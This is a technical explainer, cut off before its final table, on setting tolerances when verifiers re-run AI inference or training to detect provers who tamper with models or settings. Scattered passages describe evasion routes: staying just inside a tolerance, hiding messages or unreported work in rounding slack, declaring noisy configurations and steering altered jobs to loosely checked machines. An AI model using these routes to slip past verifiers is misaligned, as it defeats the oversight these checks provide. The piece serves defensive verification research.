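# Setting tolerances that separate honest numerical noise from tampering when AI computations are re-run

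## Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

Verification by re-execution checks a claim about an AI computation by running the computation again and comparing the results. The prover is the party that made the claim, such as a company that trained a model or an inference provider, which runs a model on its own machines and sells the answers. The verifier re-runs all of the work, or a random sample of it, on machines it trusts, using the prover's inputs and settings.

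Provers can have reasons to cheat. According to *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), an inference provider might store numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time, trim the model to save more, or place a hidden instruction before the customer's text to steer the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a higher-stakes case, in which rival states have agreed to restrain AI development but comply only while the verifier is likely to catch a lie. Other faults are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in the AI company Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the most likely words from being chosen.

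Computers round numbers, and the rounding differs from one honest run to the next, so the verifier can't demand identical results or treat every mismatch as a fault. The honest discrepancy is the difference between the results of two runs that both followed the agreed specification.

### What the verifier can compare

A neural network is a long chain of operators, each an arithmetic step such as a matrix product or a softmax (which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one). The weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass from one operator to the next. At the end of the chain, a language model produces logits, one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampling program then picks a token, either the one with the highest score or one chosen using random numbers.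 If the original run and the re-run use the same seed for those random numbers, equal logits give equal tokens.

Small numerical differences usually leave the text unchanged, because a slight change in the scores rarely alters which token scores highest. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, a slight change can reverse their order. The texts then differ from that point on, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from Thinking Machines, describes sending one prompt about Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times. The model always chose the top-scoring token, yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

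In each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, works backwards through the operators to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the steps that followed, and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early rounding difference carries into every later step.

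### Number formats and unit roundoff

Nearly all of these values are floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. Each has a sign, a significand that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The significand holds a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds results that don't fit. In an example from Thinking Machines with three significant digits, the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer stores 1250.

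In a binary format with *p* significant digits, a correctly rounded operation returns the available number nearest to its exact result *z*. That number equals *z*(1 + *ε*), where the relative error *ε* is at most *u* = 2^-*p* in magnitude. This bound, *u*, is called the unit roundoff. It does not hold for results too large for the format or very close to zero. The values below for FP32, FP16, BF16 and FP8 follow *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a study of how programmers test low-precision code. FP8 has two versions, E4M3 with one more significant digit and E5M2 with a wider range, as described in *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026).

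| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Unit roundoff *u* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 2^-24 (about 0.00000006) | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 2^-11 (about 0.0005) | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2^-8 (about 0.004) | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 2^-4 (about 0.06) | 448 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 2^-3 (0.125) | 57,344 |

*p* is one more than the number of stored fraction bits, because the leading digit of a normal binary number is always 1 and so isn't stored. BF16, a common format for activations and weights, can represent only even numbers above 256, so 256 + 1 gives 256.

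Programs usually mix formats. A typical matrix routine multiplies BF16 numbers, adds up the products in FP32 and rounds the total back to BF16 for storage. If two runs reach FP32 totals that differ only in the last digit, they will usually store the same BF16 number. But when the totals lie close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, one run can round up and the other down. The stored values then differ by a whole BF16 step, which is 65,536 times the FP32 step.

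### Addition depends on order

Rounding alone would do no harm to verification if both parties rounded in the same places. They often don't, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Take FP32 and the three numbers 1, 10^8 and -10^8. Near 10^8 the available FP32 numbers lie 8 apart, so 1 + 10^8 rounds back to 10^8. Hence

(1 + 10^8) - 10^8 = 0, whereas 1 + (10^8 - 10^8) = 1.

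Both runs round every operation correctly. The example is extreme because the large terms cancel, leaving only the part lost to rounding. In most sums, the results from the two orders differ only in the last digit or so.

Reduction order is the order in which a computer adds the terms of a long sum. It matters a great deal in neural networks because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands. Averages, softmax and attention (the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens) also contain long sums.

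### What changes the reduction order

An honest re-run can give different numbers if it uses a different chip. NVIDIA's processors contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, and the hardware design fixes the order of the innermost additions. Cankaya notes that one such circuit on the A100 adds eight BF16 products to a running total in a single operation. Other generations group the terms differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) compares the same four-term FP16 product on two chips. The terms were 65504, 0.001, -65504 and 0.001, and the exact answer is about 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. Chips also differ in ways unrelated to the order of addition, since many approximate exponentials and square roots with built-in tables.

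Above the level of the circuit, software sets the order of addition. A kernel, the program that carries out an operator on the chip, cuts the matrices into tiles, divides the tiles among the chip's processors and combines the partial sums. Many kernels can compute the same matrix product, and the choice among them depends on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the library version. The manual for *cuBLAS* (2026), NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic, guarantees identical bits from run to run only within one release, on chips with the same architecture and number of processors. The guarantee does not hold in certain modes, such as when several streams of work run at once. An upgrade does not always change the results. On the A100, Cankaya found identical activations under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but different ones under 11.8 and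 12.1.

Batch size is a less obvious cause. Inference providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes from moment to moment. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, show why this reaches into an individual answer. Suppose one request needs the sum of four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. When it is alone on the chip, the kernel gives half the sum to each of two processors to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests in the batch there is enough work to go round, so one processor adds *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right. With the FP32 values 1, 10^8, -10^8 and 1, the split version gives 0 and the left-to-right version gives 1. (The true sum is 2.)

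In Cankaya's experiments, the number and shape of the other requests in a batch affected the answer, but their content never did. The verifier can therefore reproduce the effect of a batch without seeing other customers' text, provided the prover recorded the batch size.

Large models run on several chips. Under tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of the matrices and computes part of every sum. The parts are then added together, so changing the number of chips changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to prevent this by adding numbers in pairs, following a tree that stays the same for any number of chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of whole layers, so no sum is split between chips. Cankaya saw no change in the output when spreading a model over one, two and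 four chips in this way.

A verifier with the same chip and software as the prover can still get different numbers if it processes the tokens differently. A language model handles a prompt in one pass over all its tokens (prefill), then generates its reply one token at a time (decode). A verifier already has the finished reply, so it can run the prompt and reply together in prefill, which Karvonen and colleagues put at three to five times the throughput of decode. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they may group the additions differently, which can change how the results round. Thinking Machines describes an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and treats stored tokens separately from new ones. With 80 stored and 48 new tokens, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. Processing the same 128 tokens in one pass takes only four blocks,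 so the additions are grouped differently.

### Results that vary and results that merely differ

People use the word nondeterminism for two separate things here, and the distinction matters for setting a tolerance.

Running the same program twice on the same chip with the same input can give different results. Some kernels have many processors add their partial results to a single memory location using atomic additions. These ensure that every contribution is counted, but the order depends on which processor finishes first, so the rounded total can change between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports repeated sums of a million numbers computed this way. When every term was added atomically, the results did not follow a Gaussian distribution, so a verifier should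 not assume that this noise does.

The other kind is a result that repeats exactly in one configuration but changes in another. The chips, kernels and batch sizes above mostly produce this kind of difference. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI work) and got the same bits every time. In a separate test, they computed the first row of a product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each is repeatable. NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries let a programmer choose sums with no guarantee of repeatability, sums that repeat on one GPU, or sums that match across different GPUs. The last option takes 20% to 30% longer on large problems.

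Atomic additions are now rare in ordinary inference. Cankaya tested models from several families and traced all the run-to-run variation to certain kernels that unpack integer-compressed weights. Switching Qwen 3 8B to another kernel made its results repeatable. Training is more likely to vary between runs because several common backward-pass kernels use atomic additions, though deterministic replacements exist.

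A verifier that measures honest discrepancy by running the job ten times on its own machine can set the tolerance too low. If the kernels contain no atomic additions, all ten runs will agree to the last bit and the measured discrepancy will be zero. With a tolerance of zero, the verifier would reject an honest prover for using a different chip.

A verifier can insist on exact agreement, within limits. Cankaya argues that inference is reproducible bit for bit if the prover records the chip model, weights, parallel layout, software versions and batch size, and no atomic additions occur. He demonstrates this with a program that imitates several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues achieve the same for matrix products. Another option is to make kernel results independent of batch size, but Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by up to 74%. Their remedy,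 padding every decode batch to one fixed size, has much less overhead but holds only for one combination of hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services mix chip types and custom kernels. That seems right wherever the prover may choose among several configurations or can't document the one it used.

### The tolerance and its two errors

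A verifier that can't demand exact agreement needs a tolerance, the largest discrepancy it will accept. It computes some measure *S* of the distance between the prover's numbers and its own, and accepts the claim if *S* is no greater than a threshold *τ*. Two things can go wrong. A false accusation is an honest run that the verifier rejects. A missed fraud is a run that broke the specification and that the verifier accepts. (Papers disagree on whether a "positive" is an accepted run or a flagged one, so "false positive" can mean either error.)

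A provider could advertise a model with BF16 weights and secretly serve a four-bit version, which takes roughly a quarter of the memory. One four-bit format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale factor that a block of weights shares. Ignoring the scale factor, a weight of 2.6 becomes 3, whereas BF16 would store it as 2.59375. This rounding shifts the logits, but the model still writes fluent text and the customer may notice nothing.

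Suppose the verifier averages the gap in logits over each reply. In this invented example, honest providers on various permitted chips produce average gaps between 0.01 and 0.05, and the compressed model produces average gaps between 0.04 and 0.20. If the tolerance is 0.03, the verifier accuses some honest providers, while a tolerance of 0.10 clears them all but also passes a good share of the compressed replies. No setting removes both errors, because the two ranges overlap between 0.04 and 0.05. The verifier can only shrink the overlap, for example by allowing fewer configurations or by pooling the evidence from many replies before it decides.

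Programmers who test kernels face the same trade-off even when no one is tampering. Shi found that the default tolerances in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, flagged 24% of correct runs in one collection of kernels. By contrast, a test in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, allowed an absolute error of 0.5 plus 50% of the reference value and missed a real memory fault, partly because of gaps in what the test covered.

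A cheating prover is a worse problem than any bug because it can learn the tolerance and stay just inside it. Cankaya points out that the room left for rounding can also be used to smuggle out hidden messages or to run unreported work alongside the declared job. Widening a tolerance to avoid flagging honest provers therefore gives dishonest ones more room to cheat undetected.

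## Which runs count as honest, and how far apart they are

A tolerance has to cover the differences between honest runs, and the size of those differences depends on the set-up. Two runs with the same chip, software and batch size usually agree to the last bit, while a new version of a software library can shift a model's activations by several percent. Before measuring anything, the verifier has to decide which set-ups the prover may use.

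### Permitted configurations

The specification for a job fixes the model's weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. The prover can often choose the rest, including the chip, software, parallel layout and batch size. A permitted configuration is a combination of these four that the specification allows.

The largest honest discrepancy is the greatest distance between the verifier's results and those from any permitted configuration, over every input the verifier might check. It is zero if the verifier's own configuration is the only one permitted and its kernels use no atomic additions. Permitting another configuration can raise the maximum but can't lower it. Two verifiers can therefore both measure honest discrepancy correctly and get very different values, because one permits a single chip and the other permits ten.

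The set of honest runs can become very large. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 inference engines, the programs that load a model and serve its answers. They ran five of them on one H100, along with Hugging Face's Transformers library as a reference, using the same weights and a batch size of one. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems under Transformers and 61.9% under an engine called Ollama. Rounding explains only part of gaps like this. Pape and colleagues also trace them to default settings, which make engines process the logits differently before picking a token. An engine that processes the logits differently is doing a different calculation, and the specification should rule it out rather than set a tolerance wide enough to allow it. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar judgement when they left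 one library out of their honest pool.

### Measured differences between honest runs

Cankaya tested which of the prover's choices matter. He rented NVIDIA chips from two cloud companies and ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers, with no special settings for repeatability. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. When comparing replies, he fed the same tokens to both runs so that one changed word couldn't alter the text that followed. He measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the two runs' log-probabilities or internal activations.

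When he fixed the whole configuration, repeated runs matched bit for bit. A100s from the two suppliers also matched each other, which rules out manufacturing variation as a cause. The exceptions were the integer-compressed models whose kernels use atomic additions. For Qwen 3 8B, the repeatable alternative is the vLLM kernel Marlin.

Software updates can cause large differences. Switching between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 on an A100 changed the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B (the activations that pass from layer to layer) by 1% to 5% of their magnitude, and the error built up through the layers. Cankaya attributes this to changes in which kernels NVIDIA's matrix library selects. He roughly ranks number format and precision first among the causes, followed by the program that computes attention and then the chip model. Batch size, tensor-parallel layout and the choice between prefill and decode come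 last.

He also tested which changes a verifier could still detect when re-running the work on a different chip. He measured the discrepancy between runs that differed in both chip and one other setting, and divided it by the discrepancy between runs that differed only in chip. A ratio near 1 means the verifier can't detect the change in the other setting.

| Setting that differs, besides the chip (A100 or H100) | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
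|---|---|---|
| Four-bit compression method | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention program | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of chips under tensor parallelism | 0.90 | not measured |

The last three rows show that a broad permitted set can hide misreporting. If the prover may use either chip, the verifier can't tell from the numbers whether the prover misreported the batch size. Re-running a decoded reply in prefill also hid the batch size, even when both runs used an A100.

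Batch size can still change the text a great deal. In the Thinking Machines experiment, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. A verifier that used that answer as its reference and required identical text would have rejected 922 honest replies. With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, serving 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with those kernels and 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for another serving program, SGLang.

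Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured matrix multiplication alone in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. They multiplied identical FP32 matrices of seven shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using NVIDIA's standard library. No shape gave the same bits on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88% to 99% of the entries differed, but the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale. That is far below the 1% to 5% from the CUDA change, partly because this test covered one operator in a precise format, whereas hidden states carry errors from every earlier layer.

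Small numerical differences can change the output substantially when the input is sensitive. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on an A100 with one attention program and 0.50 on an H100 with another. Changing the engine on the H100 as well raised it to 0.56. All three set-ups ran the same model at the same precision. A verifier calibrated only on easy questions would probably have flagged the 0.18 gap between the lowest and highest values as suspicious.

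### Clusters and pooled percentiles

Honest discrepancies fall into clusters rather than spreading smoothly around a typical value. Cankaya ran one 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products and compared the hidden states. These were identical across the ten runs on each product, and the seven products fell into four groups. The table gives the L2 distances between the groups.

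| | A100 (two versions) | A40 | H100 (two versions), H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (two versions) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 (two versions), H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, call a group of set-ups that give the same results an equivalence class. They tried to make images that an image classifier would label differently on different chips. They succeeded for the RTX8000 and the H100, but failed for the RTX8000 and the RTX2080Ti, which belong to the same generation. Chips of the same generation can still give different results. NVIDIA's A100 and A40 are both Ampere chips, but they are 0.496 apart in the table.

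A common way to set a tolerance is to pool the honest runs and take a high percentile. With clusters, that percentile depends on how many runs come from each one. If configuration *c* supplies a share *w*(*c*) of the runs, the pooled distribution is the mixture

P(*S* ≤ *s*) = Σ *w*(*c*) P(*S* ≤ *s* | *c*),

where *S* is the measured discrepancy and the sum runs over the configurations. Suppose the verifier uses an A100 and calibrates on the prompt in the table, with 96 runs on A100s and 4 on H100s. The 95th percentile is then zero, and the verifier will reject every honest H100 run. With 90 runs on A100s and 10 on H100s, the 95th percentile is 0.526 and every honest run passes. The chips are the same in both cases, and only the number of each that the verifier happened to rent has changed. Real calibrations use many prompts, which blur each spike into a hump, but the percentile still depends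 on the shares.

The pooled error rate can also be misleading because it averages over provers with different hardware. In the 96-to-4 case, the verifier falsely accuses 4% of honest runs overall, but the rate is 0% for provers with A100s and 100% for provers with H100s.

Computing the percentile separately for each configuration avoids this. The verifier can then apply the largest percentile to everyone or, if the prover declares its configuration, use the percentile for that configuration. Separate tolerances are tighter, but a cheating prover could declare the noisiest configuration to get the loosest tolerance, so the verifier would need some way to check the declaration. Wimbauer and colleagues show that such a check is possible. They trained classifiers on replies from 30 combinations of engine, attention program and chip. At temperature zero (always taking the top-scoring token), the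 classifiers identified all three components from the text alone without error, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. Accuracy fell with random sampling, to an average of 58% for the chip at the highest temperature they tried.

### Designing a calibration

The calibration set is the set of trusted honest runs that the verifier uses to estimate the spread of honest discrepancies. Karvonen and colleagues built theirs from 2,000 chat prompts, with roughly a million output tokens for each configuration. The configurations included one H200, four H200s, one A100 and four A100s, all running vLLM. When these were pooled, differences between A100s and H200s hid a prover's increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When prover and verifier used the same chip, layout and engine, the same method detected the change within a few thousand tokens.

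A good set of honest runs covers each equivalence class of chips, and the verifier should identify those classes by running the workload rather than by product name. Even then, two chips can agree on some matrix shapes and not others. Cooper and colleagues found that the A100 and the H100 matched on three of the seven shapes they tested, apparently because the library happened to use the same kernel on both chips.

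The effect of batch size also depends on prompt length. Cankaya found that in prefill the effect disappeared for sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens. In decode, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but these matches became rarer as the sequence grew. A verifier that calibrated only on long prompts in prefill would conclude that batch size makes no difference, and might then accuse honest provers that serve short prompts.

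Because of these interactions, changing one factor at a time can miss the worst case. Testing every combination is safer, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four chip classes, three library versions, three parallel layouts and five batch sizes make 180 configurations. Comparing every pair would take 16,110 comparisons per input, but a verifier that commits to one configuration of its own needs only 180. A smaller test can still be informative. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) used 12 configurations and recorded where the replies first diverged.

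The inputs should resemble the traffic the verifier will check, with some near-ties added, and they must be identical across runs, token for token. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so test runs that spanned more than one day used different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of the replies appear to differ between chips. A verifier that treated those differences as hardware noise would have set its tolerance far too wide.

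The verifier should test its tolerance on a configuration that was not used to set it. Karvonen and colleagues split their data by token, so each configuration appeared in both the training half and the test half. That tests the method on new tokens from familiar configurations, but an honest prover may use an unfamiliar one. To test for this, the verifier leaves out one whole configuration, sets the tolerance from the others, counts how many of the omitted runs it would reject, and repeats this for every configuration. With the distances in the table and an A100 as the verifier's chip, leaving out the H100 group gives a maximum of 0.496, from the A40. A tolerance set at that maximum would reject all the H100 runs, which are at 0.526.

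Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a new configuration is a random draw from the same population as the *n* already in the calibration set. Each of the *n* + 1 configurations is equally likely to have the largest discrepancy, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With three configurations in the set, the chance is one in four, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. Running the original three configurations thousands more times doesn't help. A new chip design isn't really a random draw, so even these figures may be optimistic. The verifier can add a safety margin above the observed maximum, but has to judge how large to make it without having seen the machines it is meant to cover.

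When a new chip arrives, the verifier should run the calibration inputs on a trusted copy before accepting claims from it. If the results match an existing class, as the H200's matched the H100's, nothing needs to change. Otherwise the chip should get its own tolerance, since raising the shared one would give every prover more room to tamper. Until the calibration is done, a mismatch on the new chip is only weak evidence of tampering, and the verifier could ask the prover to repeat sampled jobs on a permitted chip. *EigenAI* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring deterministic inference to run on a single chip architecture.

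Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler calibration for everyday use. The verifier keeps one reference set-up and chooses a small change to it, such as storing attention data in FP8 or raising the temperature to 1.1. It then accepts any run that differs from the reference by no more than this change does. The method needs only one machine, but the limit depends on the change the verifier chooses, not on how much honest machines differ. An honest configuration could therefore exceed the limit, and a prover could make the chosen change and pass.

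Who runs the calibration also matters, because a prover gains from a wide tolerance. If the tolerance is set to the largest discrepancy among honest runs, the prover can get compressed models accepted by labelling a single run of one as honest. The prover could also propose a genuine but unusually noisy configuration that it never intends to use. The prover can reasonably nominate configurations, since it knows what hardware it owns, but the verifier or a neutral party should do the runs on hardware under its own control. In an agreement between rival states, the verifier may be tempted to set the tolerance so narrow that the other side's honest runs look like tampering. Publishing the inputs, code and results would let both sides repeat the calibration.

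### The argument for exact matching

If the verifier could reproduce the prover's configuration exactly, as Cankaya argues it can, the tolerance would be zero and all this work would be unnecessary. A false declaration would then usually cause a mismatch, unless the true and declared configurations belong to the same equivalence class.

Exact matching also keeps records small, because the prover can store just a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the data) of one activation tensor deep in the model. Changing a single bit of the tensor gives an unrelated hash, so the verifier can check for equality by comparing hashes instead of full tensors. Such hashes don't work with a tolerance, because tensors that differ only slightly also have unrelated hashes.

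The argument assumes, among other things, that the software uses no atomic additions. Most current inference software meets this condition, but the verifier should test it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 20 repeat runs of one model on the same input and GPU set-up, of which 16 matched the first run token for token and 4 did not. Whatever the cause, a zero tolerance would have led to four false accusations. The verifier can find such cases with little effort by repeating the job on the declared configuration before the rule takes effect.

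The verifier must also know which kernels ran, which a list of software versions may not show. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, changed one kernel in vLLM and kept the model, prompts, chip and all other settings the same. In the largest test, none of the 64 replies matched. Each kernel had reproduced its own results exactly in repeat tests on a smaller set of prompts, even after restarts. vLLM picks the kernel when it loads the model, based on the hardware and various settings, and records the choice only in its most detailed logs.

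Some software times several candidate kernels on the machine itself and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on three chips, it picked the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the same chip changed the choice for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast. The prover would therefore have to log which kernel it used or fix the choice in advance.

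Batch size is easy to record because it is one number per forward pass. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the log also needs the length and status of each request. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) warns that when software changes how much of a shared chip a job may use, the output can depend on what the chip's other users are doing. A prover that shares chips in this way would have to record the allocation too, or stop sharing them for work that the verifier may check.

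Finally, the verifier needs the same chip or an accurate emulator of it. Cankaya's emulator reproduces each rounding step. For the A100's tensor cores, it aligns the products to the largest exponent, drops the bits outside a 26-bit window and adds the rest as integers. For the chip's approximate exponential function, he recorded the output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table. He also catalogued which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix shape.

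The emulator matched the feed-forward part of a Qwen3-4B layer exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, the attention part also matched across 71 million values, and so did a pass through all 36 layers. The main failure was on the H100 with a 100-token input, where the library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't cover, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix product differed. The mismatch disappeared with 250 tokens. The emulator doesn't yet handle training, other manufacturers' chips, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Most of the largest models are of this type.

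Badash and colleagues worked out the tensor cores' arithmetic independently by feeding them test matrices. They found that Ampere chips add 16 products in two stages, while Hopper chips add them all in one. Their simulator reproduced 100,000 random matrix products without an error, but they have not yet built it into a whole model.

Emulation is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one of them is 1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of including a false one. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could do the checking, whatever the size of the prover's operation.

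Another approach is to make different chips produce the same bits. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of addition according to the shape of the matrices and avoid tensor cores. All seven matrix products they tested matched on the three chips. The kernels don't cover attention or normalisation, and they give up the advantage of tensor cores, which Badash and colleagues put at tenfold or more for some calculations.

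### Mixed fleets and custom kernels

Karvonen and colleagues give the usual reply, that real services mix chips and custom kernels. Wimbauer and colleagues call a single software stack unrealistic at production scale because operators have different budgets, speed targets and model sizes.

A mixed fleet need not prevent verification, because each request runs on a particular configuration and the provider can log which one. The verifier then needs a machine or an emulator for each equivalence class in the fleet, which is expensive but finite. Large providers also don't always resist standard kernels. Cankaya cites the DeepSeek-V4 technical report, in which the developers say their deterministic, batch-independent kernels add minimal overhead.

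Custom kernels are harder to reproduce because the verifier needs their code, which a company may regard as a trade secret. A state that has signed an agreement might have to hand over the code or let inspectors run it in a secure facility. An ordinary customer cannot demand either, and often will not even learn which chip ran the request, so a statistical tolerance is the only practical choice.

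A verifier could also combine the two methods, requiring exact matches where it can reproduce the declared configuration and applying a calibrated tolerance elsewhere. A dishonest prover would then send its altered jobs to the machines checked with a tolerance. To limit this, the agreement could cap the share of work run on those machines, and the verifier could sample that work more heavily.

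## Worst-case and probabilistic bounds on rounding error

A calibration set covers only the machines that someone has run. Rounding-error analysis instead uses the number format and the length of each sum to bound how far an honest result can stray on any machine that follows the assumed rules of arithmetic. It gives usable tolerances for a single operator, but not for a whole network.

### The worst case for a dot product

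The standard model of floating-point arithmetic applies the unit roundoff to each arithmetic step. If fl(...) is the computer's result, then

fl(*x* op *y*) = (*x* op *y*)(1 + *δ*), with |*δ*| ≤ *u*,

where op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The value of *δ* changes from one operation to the next.

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, *s* = *a*₁*b*₁ + ... + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ. With three terms added from left to right, the computer gets

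*ŝ* = ((*a*₁*b*₁(1 + *ε*₁) + *a*₂*b*₂(1 + *ε*₂))(1 + *δ*₂) + *a*₃*b*₃(1 + *ε*₃))(1 + *δ*₃),

where each *ε* comes from a multiplication and each *δ* from an addition. If we multiply out the brackets, *a*₁*b*₁ carries three error factors and *a*₃*b*₃ carries two. With *n* terms, no term carries more than *n* factors in any order of addition, because it goes through one multiplication and at most *n* - 1 additions. A product of *n* such factors differs from 1 by at most

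*γ*ₙ = *nu*/(1 - *nu*),

as long as *nu* is below 1. Adding up the largest possible error in every term gives

|*ŝ* - *s*| ≤ *γ*ₙ*M*, where *M* = |*a*₁*b*₁| + ... + |*a*ₙ*b*ₙ|.

The bound is proportional to *M*, which can be far larger than the answer. In the earlier example of adding 1, 10^8 and -10^8 in FP32, *M* is about 2 × 10^8 and there are two additions, so the bound allows an error of about 24 in a sum whose true value is 1. A check using this bound would accept both honest answers, 0 and 1, but it would also accept 20.

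Two honest runs on the same inputs are both approximating the same exact *s*. The distance between them is therefore at most the sum of their two errors:

|*ŝ*₁ - *ŝ*₂| ≤ |*ŝ*₁ - *s*| + |*s* - *ŝ*₂| ≤ 2*γ*ₙ*M*.

If the runs use different formats, each contributes its own *γ*ₙ. The verifier doesn't need to know the prover's reduction order, but it can set a tighter tolerance if it knows the order. When a program adds 4,096 products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 12 additions. Including the multiplication, that makes 13 error factors instead of 4,096, so the bound is about 315 times smaller.

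### Why typical errors are smaller

The worst case occurs only if every rounding error has the largest possible size and pushes the total in the same direction. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, most of them cancel, and the total error grows in proportion to √*n* instead of *n*, like a random walk. Numerical analysts used this as a rule of thumb for decades. Higham and Mary (2019) turned it into a theorem that holds for every *n* in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*.

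They assume that the rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero. Taking the logarithm of a product of *n* error factors turns it into a sum of *n* small independent terms, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such a sum strays far from its mean. In place of *γ*ₙ they get

*γ̃*ₙ(*λ*) = exp(*λ*√*n* *u* + *nu*²/(1 - *u*)) - 1, which is close to *λ*√*n* *u* when that is small.

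The verifier chooses *λ*, and for a single product of error factors, the bound fails with probability at most about 2exp(-*λ*²/2), which is 0.067% for *λ* = 4.

A dot product of *n* terms contains *n* such products of factors. Higham and Mary's proof requires the bound to hold for all of them at once, so it adds up the *n* chances of failure. With 4,096 terms and *λ* = 4, the total is about 2.7, which is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Restoring 99.93% confidence would require a *λ* of about 5.7.

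Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, avoid this loss by following the running total one step at a time. Each addition introduces a new error of at most *u* times the current total, which can't be much larger than *M*. After *n* steps the accumulated error is at most about *λ*√*n* *u* *M*, and the 0.067% chance that this bound fails applies to the whole dot product. *Stochastic rounding variance and probabilistic bounds* (2022) explains that the two proofs group the errors differently, and that Higham and Mary's grouping adds the extra factor of *n* to the probability.

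The step-by-step proof also needs a weaker assumption, called mean independence, which lets the errors depend on one another as long as each has mean zero whatever the earlier ones were. Connolly, Higham and Mary extended this version from dot products to a wide range of matrix calculations in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* (2020). They also proved that one kind of stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, always meets the condition.

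### A sum of 4,096 terms

Dot products of 4,096 terms are common in language models. The table gives each bound as a multiple of *M*, assuming the computer does every multiplication and addition in the format shown.

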